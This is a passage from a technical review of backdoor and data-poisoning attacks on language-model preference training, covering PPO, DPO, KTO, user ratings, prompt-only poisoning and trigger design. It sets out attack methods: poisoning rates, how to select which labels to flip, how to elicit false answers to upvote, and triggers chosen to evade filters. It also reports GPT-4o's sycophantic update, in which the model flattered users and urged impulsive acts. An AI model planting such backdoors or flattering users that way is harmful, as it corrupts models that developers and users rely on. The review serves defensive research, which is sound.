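For the backdoor to reach the language model in one pass of PPO, 5% of the pairs had to be poisoned, about ten times the share needed to corrupt the reward model. Language models of both sizes became vulnerable at about that rate, and the backdoor grew stronger at 10%.

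Besides the run with two passes of PPO, only the attack that poisoned just murder prompts succeeded at 3%. It worked well on that topic but carried over poorly to other harmful requests, even though the reward model had generalised from murder to everything else.

These results are harder to interpret than an attack success rate, because they consist of shifts in a distribution of scores. The sample answers in the paper's appendices give a better idea of what the backdoor did. At 5%, some triggered answers fully complied with the request, others agreed to help and then stopped, and a few rambled. At 10%, both models answered several harmful prompts that lacked the trigger with only an ellipsis. Rando and Tramèr report that average scores on clean prompts held up, but an ellipsis is harmless and could score well. A user would notice that something was wrong with such a chatbot. The unpoisoned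 models were also poor chatbots and sometimes replied "Sorry, what?"

Rando and Tramèr call the backdoor universal because it worked on prompts and topics absent from training, and they attribute this generalization to RLHF. For comparison, they trained 7B models on the same poisoned data using SFT alone, at poisoning rates of 5% and 10%. Those models learned no backdoor that worked on new prompts.

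That comparison doesn't show that SFT can't plant a general backdoor. The SFT backdoor of Sanderson and colleagues, planted with 90 poisoned refusals, also worked on harmful questions held out from training. Their poisoned examples contained openly compliant answers, whereas Rando and Tramèr's came from preference pairs, in which the "harmful" answer may be only slightly worse than the other one. That difference could explain why only Sanderson and colleagues' backdoor generalised.

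There is also less evidence that the backdoor generalises to new topics than to new prompts. Randomly chosen poisoned pairs cover the same range of topics as a test set from the same collection, so testing on that set does not measure generalisation to new topics. The murder experiment did withhold topics, and the backdoor generalised poorly. This result is not decisive, because random poisoning at 3% also failed after one pass of PPO.

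### Why reinforcement learning filters out the poison

Rando and Tramèr attribute RLHF's resistance to poisoning partly to the fact that the attacker controls neither the answers nor the scores during PPO. They also suggest that RLHF tolerates poisoned labels because it already tolerates noisy ones, since honest annotators often disagree. Their table makes the second explanation doubtful. Noisy labels enter training through the reward model, and 212 poisoned pairs were enough to corrupt it. The resistance appears during PPO, which uses no human labels.

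A better explanation is that PPO can only reinforce answers that the language model writes. The following calculation illustrates this with numbers invented for this report.

Suppose that every answer to a triggered prompt is either a refusal or a harmful answer, and that the poisoned reward model scores harmful answers higher by an amount $\Delta$. Let $p$ be the probability of a harmful answer, written as $p=\sigma(z)$, so that training changes $p$ by moving $z$. If $z_0$ is the starting value and $\beta$ is the weight of the KL penalty, the slope of the PPO objective with respect to $z$ is

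$$p\,(1-p)\,\big[\Delta-\beta\,(z-z_0)\big]$$

In the bracketed term, the KL penalty has no effect at the start, where $z=z_0$, so the reward gap pushes the model to become more harmful. As $z$ moves away from $z_0$, the penalty grows until it balances the reward gap at $z=z_0+\Delta/\beta$.

If a model starts with a 1 in 10,000 chance of giving a harmful answer, the KL weight is 0.1 and the reward gap is 1, then $z$ starts at about −9.2 and the balance lies at about 0.8, where the model gives harmful answers 69% of the time. Kusaka and colleagues assume this kind of ideal optimum in their analysis of label flipping.

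The factor $p(1-p)$ determines how quickly training reaches that point. It starts at about 0.0001, whereas it would be 0.25, or 2,500 times as large, for a model that gave both kinds of answer equally often. PPO also has to estimate the slope from a limited number of answers. One pass at 5% poisoning contains roughly 2,000 triggered prompts. If the model writes one answer to each, an average of 0.2 answers will be harmful, and about four in five passes will produce no harmful answers at all. PPO can then compare only refusals, so training provides no evidence that a harmful answer would have scored better.

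An SFT example doesn't have this problem, because the attacker supplies the harmful answer. Its gradient with respect to $z$ has magnitude $1-p$, which is close to its maximum when the answer is rare. An attacker would therefore much rather write SFT examples than label preferences.

The formula may also explain why the backdoor appeared so abruptly. If the reward gap falls from 1 to 0.5, the ideal optimum drops from 69% to about 1.5%. Rando and Tramèr found that their reward models became more confident in the wrong answer as the poison rate rose, and a steady increase in the gap could push the language model across a threshold. A higher poison rate also puts more triggered prompts into PPO, which gives the model more chances to generate a harmful answer, and the two effects reinforce each other.

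In *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models*, Razin, Zhou and colleagues (2023) proved that the expected training signal for a prompt shrinks towards zero when the model's likely answers all earn nearly the same reward, even if those answers are poor. The result applies to PPO as well as to simpler algorithms. They expected the problem to arise when training tries to reverse something a model already does, which is what an attacker tries to do when turning refusals into compliance.

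They also checked that unlucky sampling was not the only cause of the problem. In small classification tasks, they could calculate the exact slope instead of estimating it from samples. Reinforcement learning still failed to reach a high reward in reasonable time on inputs where the starting model's answers all scored alike, while supervised training reached it quickly. For a simplified linear model, they proved that the time reinforcement learning needs grows at least with the inverse square of the reward's initial standard deviation, while the time supervised training needs grows only with the logarithm of the inverse. In the example above, the standard deviation is about 0.01, so the inverse square is about 10,000 and the logarithm of the inverse is about 4.6. These figures show how training time scales and are not counts of training steps.

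A small amount of SFT greatly improved the results of their language experiments. On a question-answering dataset, reinforcement learning alone reached an average training reward of 0.10, compared with 0.54 when a full SFT stage came first. On some datasets, an SFT stage with only 1% of the inputs and 40% of the usual training steps was enough to reach 96% of the reward achieved with full SFT. The models were small and old (GPT-2 and T5-base), and the experiments did not involve an attack. Still, the result suggests that a few harmful examples in the SFT data could make a poisoned reward model more effective.

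*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) explains why the accuracy figures in the table are a poor guide to the final result. It proves that training with even a perfectly accurate reward model can be arbitrarily slow, and slower than training with one that ranks almost every pair wrongly. Accuracy measures only which answer in a pair gets the higher score, but the speed of learning depends on how far apart the scores are for answers the language model is likely to write. Experiments with models of up to 8 billion parameters supported the theory.

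The same poisoned reward model could therefore strongly affect one language model and barely affect another. Rando and Tramèr's test pairs contained harmful answers that other models had written for Anthropic's dataset. If the language model in training writes only refusals, it never produces the harmful answers needed for the comparisons that the poison reversed.

The calculation assumes only two possible scores, which probably makes PPO look more resistant than it is. Real reward models give many different scores. When the trigger is present, a hesitant refusal may score slightly higher than a firm one, and a partial answer higher still. PPO could then move towards the payload in small steps, without having to find a fully harmful answer by chance.

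### When the payload is already common

If the poison fails because its payload is rare, a payload that the language model already produces often should pass through PPO easily. Two other early studies fit this prediction.

Shi, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *BadGPT*, presented their attack as the first backdoor against the reinforcement learning stage of a language model. They fine-tuned GPT-2 with a reward model built on DistilBERT, a small text-processing network. The task was to classify film reviews as positive or negative, and the trigger was "cf", the same kind of rare string that Kurita and colleagues had used. With 10% of the reward model's training data poisoned, the attack succeeded on 97.23% of triggered inputs in the reward model and 98.37% in the finished language model. Accuracy on clean reviews fell from 93.76% to 92.64%.

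The backdoor worked at least as well in the language model as in the reward model. In the examples that Shi and colleagues give, the model answers with one of two words, so PPO would sample the attacker's answer almost immediately and could reinforce it. Razin and colleagues also found few vanishing training signals in a task built on the same collection of film reviews. However, *BadGPT* is weak evidence about attacks by annotators, because its attacker controls the whole training process and releases the finished model. Choosing between "positive" and "negative" is also much closer to the classification tasks of earlier backdoor research than to writing a harmful answer.

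*RLHFPoison* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) describes an attack with a more realistic payload. It makes a chatbot write longer answers, which costs money because providers usually charge by the token. The method, RankPoison, chooses which preference labels to flip in three steps. It first finds pairs in which annotators preferred the shorter answer. It then discards the pairs in which flipping the label would do the most damage to safety, as judged by a clean reward model. From the rest, it picks the pairs with the largest difference in length. Kusaka and colleagues later made the attack more efficient.

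The RankPoison experiment trained LLaMA-7B, an earlier Meta model, on the harmlessness labels of PKU-SafeRLHF, a public dataset of about 330,000 pairs, with 5% of the labels flipped. The average answer grew from 63 to 86 tokens. The poisoned model wrote a longer answer than the clean model on 73.1% of test prompts, compared with 57.1% when the flipped pairs were chosen at random from those with a shorter preferred answer. RankPoison raised the share of harmful answers from 7.4% to 9.9%, while random flips raised it to 13.7%.

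The attack changed the reward model little. The model gave the longer of two answers the higher score in 41.5% of test pairs before the attack and 50.2% afterwards, so it had only stopped favouring short answers. Yet the language model's answers became more than a third longer. Rando and Tramèr's reward model changed far more at 0.5% poisoning, where its triggered accuracy fell by 31 percentage points, but the language model showed no backdoor. A chatbot's answers vary in length, so PPO always has some longer ones to reward. When the chatbot refuses harmful requests, PPO has far fewer harmful answers to reward.

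The same method made models use exclamation marks, which appeared in 76.3% of answers after the attack, compared with 1.7% for a model trained on clean labels. If the model used them about as rarely before PPO, about 34 of every 2,000 answers sampled during PPO would contain one, so even a payload that appears in one or two answers out of a hundred is common enough for PPO to reinforce.

Wang and colleagues also tried a backdoor. They flipped labels only on questions containing "How", a word already common in the data, so that the model would write longer answers to those questions. The results show a clear difference between the two models:

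| | Questions with "How" | Other questions |
|---|---|---|
| Clean reward model scores the longer answer higher | 32.9% | 43.6% |
| Poisoned reward model scores the longer answer higher | 64.8% | 44.3% |
| Average answer from the clean language model | 65 tokens | 62 tokens |
| Average answer from the poisoned language model | 81 tokens | 71 tokens |

The reward model learned a precise backdoor, with a large change on "How" questions and almost none on others. The language model's answers to "How" questions became about 24% longer, but its other answers also became about 14% longer. The share of harmful answers to questions without the trigger rose from 8.5% to 14.3%. A model that learns to write longer answers to some questions may become wordier overall, and an attacker who wants a hidden backdoor cannot rely on PPO to limit the change to questions with the trigger.

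RankPoison requires more of its attacker than the "SUDO" attack does, because the attacker must see the whole dataset to choose the most useful pairs. An ordinary annotator sees only part of it. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this, and add that the attack is weaker than it might be partly because the attacker cannot directly influence reinforcement learning. Like Rando and Tramèr, they found that longer PPO training makes the language model more vulnerable.

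### How far the resistance extends

Rando and Tramèr conclude that RLHF is surprisingly robust, and that a real-world attacker would probably struggle to poison 5% of the data. Whether 5% is a lot depends on who does the labelling, since one annotator in a team of twenty with equal workloads produces that much.

The experiment made the attack easier because the developer did not check for malicious labels and, more importantly, reused the annotators' prompts in PPO. Without that reuse, the reward model would still contain the backdoor, but PPO might not have a chance to transfer it to the language model.

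Other features of the experiment may have made the attack harder than it would be in practice. Rando and Tramèr used a finished dataset whose answers came from other models. A real annotator would be talking to the developer's own model and could look for prompts on which it sometimes gives harmful answers, which PPO could then reinforce. Many developers also collect preferences in several rounds, so an attacker could build on the results of the previous round.

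Rando and Tramèr note in a footnote that they left the poisoned examples in the SFT data too, to keep the set-up simple. This complicates the 5% figure, because their language models had already been trained to give the attacker's preferred answers to triggered prompts before PPO began. SFT alone did not produce a universal backdoor, but it could still have made harmful answers more likely. Rando and Tramèr state that the attack also works with clean SFT data.

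The closest test on newer models casts doubt on that. Sanderson and colleagues tested Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters and three sizes of Qwen3, an open model family from Alibaba. They used the same Anthropic data and again reused the poisoned prompts in PPO. When they poisoned 5% of the preference pairs but kept the SFT data clean, the attack success rate stayed near zero. For Llama 3, the scores of triggered and ordinary answers diverged only when the SFT data was also poisoned.

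Other differences between the two studies could explain their conflicting results. The many refusals in Sanderson and colleagues' SFT data would make harmful answers rarer from the start. Sanderson and colleagues also counted an attack as successful only if the model complied with the request, whereas Rando and Tramèr looked for a drop in scores. Nobody has repeated the "SUDO" experiment with SFT poisoning as the only difference, so the contribution of SFT poisoning to the 5% result is unknown.

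Findings on model size also differ. Rando and Tramèr found no difference between models with 7 and 13 billion parameters. In Sanderson and colleagues' tests, the attack failed on the smallest Qwen3 model, with 1.7 billion parameters, even with poisoned SFT data and 10% of the preference pairs poisoned, but it worked on the larger models. They suggest that the attack needs a minimum model capacity. That would mean larger models are no safer, but one resistant model is weak evidence.

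Reinforcement learning is still not a safety barrier in itself. *Token Buncher* (2025) considers an attacker who controls the reward outright and uses it to train a model to be harmful, and reports that fewer than 100 training steps were enough to get past most built-in safety training. According to *Bait* (2026), several recent studies agree that harmful reinforcement learning does more damage than SFT on harmful examples, partly because the model keeps its other abilities.

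These results are compatible with the near-zero success of a poisoned reward model because the conditions are very different. An attacker who controls the whole reward can reward harm on every prompt, whereas the poisoned reward model in the "SUDO" attack at 5% still rewards harmlessness on about nineteen prompts in twenty. Until the language model learns to treat triggered prompts differently, training on the untriggered prompts probably makes it refuse more often on all prompts, so harmful answers to triggered prompts become even rarer.

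Guo, Shi and colleagues (2026) observed in *Backdoors in RLVR* that models that refuse reliably in ordinary use can still produce harmful answers when sampled many times. They studied reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which has no reward model to poison. With about 200 poisoned prompts, 2% of the training set on average, they planted a backdoor in Qwen2.5, Llama 3 and Mistral models by rewarding these rare answers. The attacker in that study could make the model write harmful answers during training, which an annotator who only flips labels cannot do.

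## Attacks on direct preference training and on user ratings

When an annotator poisons PPO training, the attack depends on the model writing a harmful answer during training. DPO trains on the two answers already in each preference pair, so if the attacker has marked a harmful answer as chosen, the model trains on the text of that answer. The leading companies have mostly stopped using DPO, but *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* describes it as especially popular for learning from preferences collected in advance. Any team that trains on a downloaded public preference dataset is learning this way.

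### What DPO does with a poisoned pair

For a single pair, DPO moves the model's weights $\theta$ in the direction

$$\beta\;\sigma\big(s_\pi(x,y^-)-s_\pi(x,y^+)\big)\,\Big[\nabla_\theta\log\pi(y^+\mid x)-\nabla_\theta\log\pi(y^-\mid x)\Big]$$

The bracket is the direction that makes the chosen answer $y^+$ more probable and the rejected answer $y^-$ less probable. The $\sigma$ factor, which depends on the DPO scores $s_\pi$ of the two answers, determines how much the pair counts. It is 0.88 when the rejected answer scores two points higher than the chosen one, and 0.12 when it scores two points lower. The pairs the model gets most wrong therefore have the most influence on the weights.

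"Wrong" here refers to how the model has changed since training began. Jian and Yang (2026) point out in *DPOison-VL* that the model starts identical to the reference model, so both scores are zero and every pair has the same factor. A harmful answer that the model would almost never write starts with the same factor as a polite refusal, and the factors diverge only during training.

This matters for rare payloads. Take again the hypothetical model that has a 1 in 10,000 chance of answering a triggered prompt harmfully, with $z$ as the log-odds of a harmful answer and $z_0$ as its starting value. If a pair marks the harmful answer as chosen, the slope of the DPO loss with respect to $z$ has magnitude

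$$\beta\,\sigma\big(-\beta(z-z_0)\big)$$

This starts at $\beta/2$ however rare the harmful answer is. The factor $p(1-p)$, which made PPO's first steps so small, does not appear.

DPO has the same end point as PPO because it is derived from the exact solution of the PPO objective. Suppose that 73% of the labels on triggered prompts favour the harmful answer. After ideal training, the model answers harmfully 68% of the time with $\beta=0.1$, but only 0.07% of the time with $\beta=0.5$. Removing the reward model avoids the slow start, but $\beta$ still limits how far the model can move.

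### Random pairs and selected pairs

Pathmanathan, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *Is Poisoning a Real Threat to DPO?*, tested the "SUDO" design on DPO with the same Anthropic data. They trained versions of Llama 2, Mistral and Gemma, each with about 7 billion parameters, using SFT and then DPO ($\beta=0.1$). GPT-4 rated the harmfulness of each model's answers to 200 test prompts on a scale of 1 to 5. A clean reward model also scored the answers with and without the trigger.

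The researchers poisoned either random pairs or pairs picked from a ranking. To make the ranking, they trained a model on the clean data and sorted the pairs by the gap between its scores for the chosen and rejected answers, largest first. A clean model gets the top pairs most clearly right, so flipping their labels puts its scores furthest from the labels. If the two scores are four points apart, flipping the label raises the $\sigma$ factor from 0.02 to 0.98.

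The ratings for Llama 2 show how much the selection helped:

| Share of preference pairs poisoned | Random pairs, 2 passes | Selected pairs, 2 passes | Random pairs, 5 passes | Selected pairs, 5 passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.99 | 1.79 | 2.30 | 2.28 |
| 0.5% | 1.99 | 2.09 | 2.26 | 3.42 |
| 1% | 1.98 | 2.50 | 2.20 | 3.46 |
| 4% | 2.45 | 4.18 | 3.43 | 4.24 |
| 5% | 2.93 | 3.98 | 2.93 | 4.32 |

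After five passes through the data, poisoning about 212 selected pairs (0.5% of the data) did as much damage as poisoning about 1,700 random ones (4%). Pathmanathan and colleagues conclude that DPO is much easier to poison than PPO, which they say requires poisoning at least 4% of the data.

The table supports a narrower claim, that the advantage comes from selecting the pairs. With random pairs, the ratings barely moved at poisoning rates below 4%, which is close to the rate at which Rando and Tramèr's backdoor began to reach the language model through PPO. Pathmanathan and colleagues also took the PPO figures from Rando and Tramèr instead of running PPO themselves, and the two studies measured harm differently. Rando and Tramèr's main results came from a single pass of PPO, whereas 0.5% poisoning had almost no effect on DPO after two passes. Poisoning at 0.5% was also weaker on Mistral.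 After five passes, the clean reward model's scores for ordinary and triggered answers differed by 1.62 points at 0.5% poisoning, compared with 4.57 at 1% and 6.22 at 4%.

Few attackers could make the selection, because it requires the whole dataset and a copy of the victim's model trained on clean data. A different model is a poor substitute because it ranks the pairs differently. Mistral and Gemma shared 22% of their top 0.5% of pairs, while Llama 2 shared almost none with either. For an annotator who sees a weekly batch of prompts, the table's random columns are a much closer match.

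The random columns also fit poorly with the calculation above. If PPO's need to sample a harmful answer were the only obstacle, random poisoning should have worked at much lower rates under DPO. Noise in the original labels may explain part of this, since some randomly flipped labels probably reward the *safer* answer and work against the attack. Picking the clearest pairs avoids this problem. Label noise doesn't explain why Rando and Tramèr found no consistent benefit from picking pairs with a large reward gap. Pathmanathan and colleagues suspect that PPO's two stages of learning make carefully chosen poison less effective.

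Ranking pairs by gradient direction worked better than choosing them at random but worse than the simple score. Spreading the poison across different kinds of harm brought no improvement. A lower $\beta$ made the model more vulnerable, as the calculation predicts.

The researchers also flipped labels without adding a trigger, to make the model more harmful in general. This took far more poisoned data than the attack with a trigger. Flipping 25% of the labels, chosen with the score, had about the same effect as flipping 50% at random. These figures are close to those in the earlier toy calculation for an attacker without a trigger. Pathmanathan and colleagues consider 25% impractical. They recommend that developers check whether anyone has altered the prompts, since an attacker can succeed with much less poisoned data only by adding a trigger.

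### Ranking an answer higher versus writing it

DPO can also teach a model the attacker's preference without teaching it to act on that preference. The clearest case is the preference experiment in *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks*, where the trigger was any prompt about artificial intelligence and the payload was unrequested negativity about AI. In each poisoned pair, the chosen answer was negative about AI, while the rejected one gave similar information without the negativity.

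With 10% of the pairs poisoned, Pythia-2.8B and Qwen2.5-7B both learned to rank the negative answer higher in about 99% of the poisoned pairs. But on new prompts about AI, the share of negative answers they wrote rose only from 1% to 30% for Pythia-2.8B and from 1% to 7% for Qwen2.5-7B.

For example, suppose a model gives neutral answers to a prompt 99% of the time and negative ones 1% of the time, with many different answers of each kind. The preference pair contains a neutral answer with a probability of 0.1% and a negative one with a probability of 0.01%, so the model ranks the neutral answer higher. Training can reverse the ranking just by cutting that neutral answer's probability to 0.001%. The other neutral answers still make up nearly 99% of the model's output.

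Long answers make it even easier to satisfy the loss, because an answer's score sums the changes in log-probability over all its tokens. If the chosen and rejected answers are each 100 tokens long, an average shift of 0.3 per token between them adds up to 30. With $\beta=0.1$, the scores differ by 3 and the $\sigma$ factor falls to 0.05. The pair then has little further effect on training, although a shift of 0.3 is equivalent to making each token only about 35% more likely. PPO doesn't have this problem, because it applies the reward to answers the model has written.

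Still, the experiment may exaggerate the gap between ranking and writing, because it tested rankings on the training pairs but writing on new prompts. Some of the gap could therefore be an ordinary failure to generalise, and testing rankings on new pairs would help show how much. Each model also had only one pass of DPO, and Pathmanathan and colleagues' results improved greatly with more passes.

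The main experiments in the same paper used SFT, where the attacker's answer is the only target. The attacker hides a backdoor in data that raises a model's score on a popular benchmark, which gives developers a reason to use the data. The benchmark score rose in all 30 combinations of task, model and scenario, and the attack success rate on new triggered inputs was between 82% and 100%, with 2% to 10% of the data poisoned. These results fit the idea that SFT transmits a payload more reliably than DPO, but the comparison is loose because the SFT experiments used different models and easier payloads, such as a one-word sentiment label or a flat refusal. The DPO runs had some of the same appeal for developers, as Qwen's helpfulness score rose from 58.2% to 76.5% after poisoned training.

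DPO can change what a model writes if the model is already familiar with the output the attacker wants. Jian and Yang attacked models that answer questions about images. In one task, they tried to make a model identify photographs of Donald Trump as Joe Biden. The attacker contributes preference pairs that correctly label the better answer, but changes the images too slightly for a person to notice. An optimisation procedure chooses these changes so that the weight update from the poisoned pairs points in nearly the same direction as an update that would cause the misidentification.

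With 2% of the data poisoned, Jian and Yang measured attack success rates of up to 98% on free-form answers to unaltered photographs. A model that can recognise Biden can already write "Joe Biden", so the attack only had to change when it does so. The attacker needs a copy of the victim's starting model to compute the updates, which is realistic if that model is open. The method also relies on tiny pixel adjustments, which have no direct equivalent in text.

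### Poisoning a model by rating its answers

An ordinary chatbot user can only write prompts and rate the replies. Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) investigated in *LLM Hypnosis* whether this is enough to teach a model something false.

Most of their experiments used Kahneman–Tversky optimization (KTO), a training method named after two psychologists who studied how people weigh gains and losses. KTO needs only single answers with a positive or negative rating, so it suits thumbs-up data better than DPO does. In the notation used for DPO, its loss is

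$$L_{\text{KTO}}=\mathbb{E}\Big[1-\sigma\Big(f\,\big(s_\pi(x,y)-\beta\,k(x)\big)\Big)\Big]$$

where $f$ is $+1$ for a thumbs up and $-1$ for a thumbs down, and $k(x)$ is the KL divergence between the current model and the starting model on the prompt $x$. The loss falls as upvoted answers become more probable than they were at the start, relative to that baseline, and as downvoted answers become less probable. Unlike DPO, KTO gives less weight to examples that the model gets very wrong. The slope of the loss is steepest when the expression inside $\sigma$ is zero, as it is when training begins, and flattens on both sides.

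To upvote a false statement, the attacker must first get the model to write it. Hillel and colleagues did this by putting a true and a false statement in the prompt and asking the model to choose one at random. The attacker then upvotes the reply whenever the model picks the false one. The randomness helps because an upvote can teach the model little if it was already certain to give that reply. The method worked on every model they tried. GPT-5 gave the false statement 43% of the time, Qwen2.5-7B 47%, and Zephyr-7B, the model in the main experiments, 68%.

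They trained Zephyr on 2,000 rated examples, of which 10% were poisoned and the rest came from the public UltraFeedback dataset. The false statement described an invented animal. Before the attack, the model chose the invented description over a correct denial in 5% of two-option questions. Afterwards it did so in 51%, or in 65% if the attacker had also put a plain question about the animal into the poisoned prompts. An attacker who could write the training answers directly reached 97%. Scores on a short test of general knowledge barely changed.

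These percentages describe which of two given options the model rated as more probable, so random guessing would score 50%. The 51% result means that the model no longer rated the invention as the less probable option, but it did not clearly favour it either. When the researchers asked open questions instead, such as what the animal was, the invented facts did not appear in the model's answers, even with datasets of up to 5,000 examples and as much as 40% poison. In a preliminary test with 10,000 examples, half of them poisoned, the invented facts appeared in 16% of answers.

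The attacker who wrote the training answers reached 93% on open questions, so KTO can teach a model new facts. But what the model learned from the ratings seems to have been limited to the unusual situation of being asked to choose at random. Hillel and colleagues expect that enough ratings would overcome this, but a single result of 16% with 5,000 poisoned examples is weak evidence for that.

Insecure code gave a very different result. The researchers upvoted programs that skip a security check when connecting to a financial website. With the same 2,000 examples, 10% of them poisoned, the model skipped the check in 60% of the programs it wrote for open requests. Hillel and colleagues suggest that it is easier to make a model favour something it has already learned than to replace what it knows. PPO showed a similar pattern with familiar payloads such as longer answers.

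They also found that the number of poisoned ratings mattered more than their share of the data. In tests with false financial news, 100 poisoned examples mixed with 10,000 clean ones still led the model to choose the false headline in 73% of two-option questions. This matches Souly and colleagues' findings on SFT and pretraining and is some of the first such evidence for ratings. But the evidence is weaker than it looks, because the unpoisoned model already chose the false headline 34% of the time.

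The attack was much less effective with DPO than with KTO. With the same poisoned material, the invented fact appeared in 11% of two-option questions and 5% of open answers. The figures for KTO were 51% and 65%, so it is hard to accept Hillel and colleagues' description of the effects as comparable. The result shows that DPO is also vulnerable, but it gives little reason to fear that a user could plant a fact in a DPO-trained model with a few hundred ratings.

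### Poisoning through prompts alone

Some developers reuse their users' prompts, but not their ratings, in reinforcement learning. An attacker can still influence training by submitting prompts that the model will train on. Chen, Guo and colleagues (2024) attacked PPO this way in *The Dark Side of Human Feedback*, without altering the reward model.

Chen and colleagues' method exploits the reward model's mistakes. Some prompts lead the language model to write a toxic answer that the reward model scores highly. If an attacker submits many such prompts, all containing a particular name, PPO reinforces toxic answers to prompts with that name. The researchers found suitable prompts by testing candidates on a small stand-in model, or constructed them so that the model would repeat a toxic sentence from the prompt. Both kinds of prompt elicit toxic answers during PPO, so the attacker does not have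 to wait for the model to produce them by chance.

The researchers used a political figure's name as the trigger in their main experiments. When constructed prompts made up 1% of a training set of about 4,000, the average toxicity score of Llama 2's answers was 0.254 with the trigger and 0.078 without it, on a scale from 0 to 1. The original model scored 0.074 with the trigger and 0.079 without it. The researchers estimate that two to ten malicious users could supply 1% of the prompts, based on the average number each user contributed to an early OpenAI model.

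The other results are less consistent. At a poison rate of 5%, the score with the trigger fell to 0.179, and even at 50% it was only 0.217. The attack got weaker with five times as much poison, which suggests that chance played a large part in the 1% result. In the smallest model tested, with 125 million parameters, the attack raised the triggered score only from 0.222 to 0.243 in one of the two training sets. The reward models were small classifiers that detect hate speech, toxic comments or negative sentiment. They probably make more mistakes for an attacker to find than a modern reward model does.

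### Ordinary ratings and the GPT-4o update

User ratings have already helped make a widely used model noticeably sycophantic, without any attacker. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April.

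OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Users sometimes favour agreeable answers, so the new signal probably amplified the shift towards sycophancy. In its early assessment, OpenAI believed that this signal, together with changes to memory and more recent data, had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The company's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, says that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. The episode shows that user ratings can help to shift a deployed model's behaviour, but OpenAI has not published a test that isolates how much they contributed.

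Because so many users tended to favor the same kind of response, they supplied as large a share of the labels as an attacker without a trigger would need.

OpenAI's testing did not prevent the release. Its automated evaluations looked good, and a small group of users who tried the new model liked it. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but the company gave more weight to the users' reactions. The user trial measured success partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of signal that had helped cause the problem, and it missed a fault that affected many kinds of conversation. A backdoor triggered only by the mention of a particular company would change the average ratings far less.

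### Training without preference labels

A developer can avoid poisoned preferences by training only with methods that use no preference labels, such as supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. Flipped labels and malicious thumbs-up ratings then cannot enter the training data.

Other methods avoid human labels but still depend on the preferences of a person or model. In Constitutional AI, an attacker would have to compromise the judging model or its instructions. A judge that scores answers against a rubric doesn't need preference pairs, but it may have been trained on them. Best-of-N selection and rejection sampling are only as trustworthy as the scorer they use.

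Methods without preference labels are open to other attacks. SFT gives the most direct route to an attacker who can add training examples, and Guo and colleagues planted a backdoor through verifiable rewards. Many developers also combine these methods with RLHF, and a single preference stage at any point in training is enough to expose the model to poisoned ratings.

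## How triggers are designed and which other inputs set them off

The triggers described so far range from "cf" and "SUDO" to any mention of the iPhone. The choice of trigger affects how easily a model learns the backdoor, who can set it off, and whether someone inspecting the training data would notice it. *BadNL* (2020), an early paper on text classifiers, recommends a pattern that a model can easily detect and that seldom appears in clean data, but that contains no rare words, so that a human reader does not notice it. These aims conflict because patterns that seldom appear in clean data usually look strange.

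### From strange triggers to natural ones

A rare string such as "cf" is the easiest trigger to learn because the model only has to recognise a token or two. Users almost never type one by accident, but it is also the easiest kind of trigger to detect. Dutta, Xu and colleagues (2025) found in *GREAT* that adding "SUDO" to a sample of 50 prompts raised perplexity by 59%, so a filter for improbable text has a good chance of catching it. One variant in *BadNL* hides zero-width characters inside an ordinary word. Readers cannot see them, but a program that lists the characters would find them immediately.

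A trigger can be an ordinary phrase, like the sentence about a film that Dai and Chen inserted into reviews. Such a phrase contains only common words, so the model has to recognise their combination. Users are more likely to set off the backdoor by accident with a trigger like "What do you think?", which many people put at the end of a message, than with "energy saving mode", which hardly anyone does. A single poisoned example may look innocent, but all of them contain the phrase, so a simple count of repeated word sequences can expose it.

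An attacker can use sentence structure or style as the trigger, so that the poisoned texts don't have to share any words. *Pruning Strategies for Backdoor Defense in LLMs* (2025) describes two established designs. Hidden Killer paraphrases each poisoned text into an uncommon grammatical pattern, a subordinate clause followed by a comma and a main clause. StyleBkd rewrites the text in the style of the Bible or of poetry. In both cases the model has to detect a property of the whole sentence. An ordinary user could easily set off the Hidden Killer trigger by accident, by beginning a question with a "When" clause, but few people write to a chatbot in biblical prose. Biblical prose is also easier to notice when inspecting the data. *Large Language Models Are Better Adversaries* (2023) notes that a more distinctive style may make a stronger trigger but stands out more.

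Style triggers probably work less well than their reported success rates suggest, because heavily rewriting a text can cause errors even in an unpoisoned classifier. Shen, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Rethink the Evaluation for Attack Strength of Backdoor Attacks*, concluded that the backdoor was not the main reason for the high success rates of style and structure triggers, and recommended subtracting the rate measured on a clean model. *Large Language Models are Good Attackers* (2024) also rates these triggers as less effective than single words. In preference data, Pathmanathan, Sehwag and colleagues (2026), in *AdvBDGen*, found plain changes of style unreliable. Triggers that a language model generated separately for each prompt worked better in their tests. These were about as effective as a fixed phrase and harder to filter out.

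A trigger can also be a topic or an entity, such as a company, which the model has to recognise by meaning however the user phrases the question. *Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) calls this a semantic trigger, in contrast to a syntactic trigger made of fixed tokens, but *Lethe* (2025) classes it as "triggerless". As with the iPhone backdoor, innocent users set it off all the time. The poisoned prompts look like ordinary questions, so an inspector would have to compare many answers on the topic to see a slant.

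When the trigger is a date or a version number, the model has to work out whether the value it sees falls before or after a cutoff. Many chatbots receive the current date in their instructions, so every user would set off the backdoor once the cutoff date had passed, while tests run before then would miss it. A date in a prompt looks normal to an inspector, but bad answers clustering after a particular date would be suspicious.

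The least specific trigger is a mood, such as anger. The model has to recognise anger in thousands of possible wordings, and any angry user could set off the backdoor. The angry phrases that Dutta and colleagues used raised the perplexity of prompts by only 2.7%, and each appeared just two to four times in the poisoned data.

### PoisonBench

In *PoisonBench*, Fu, Sharma and colleagues (2025) tested preference poisoning on 22 open models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. Their main attack makes a model bring up a brand (Tesla or Starbucks) or a political topic (Trump or immigration). They took preference pairs from Anthropic's dataset, had GPT-4o-mini work the target into the chosen answer, and added "What do you think?" to the end of the prompt. The poisoned pairs made up 3% of the preference data, or about 4,800 of 160,800 pairs. They trained each model with SFT on clean data and then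 with one pass of DPO.

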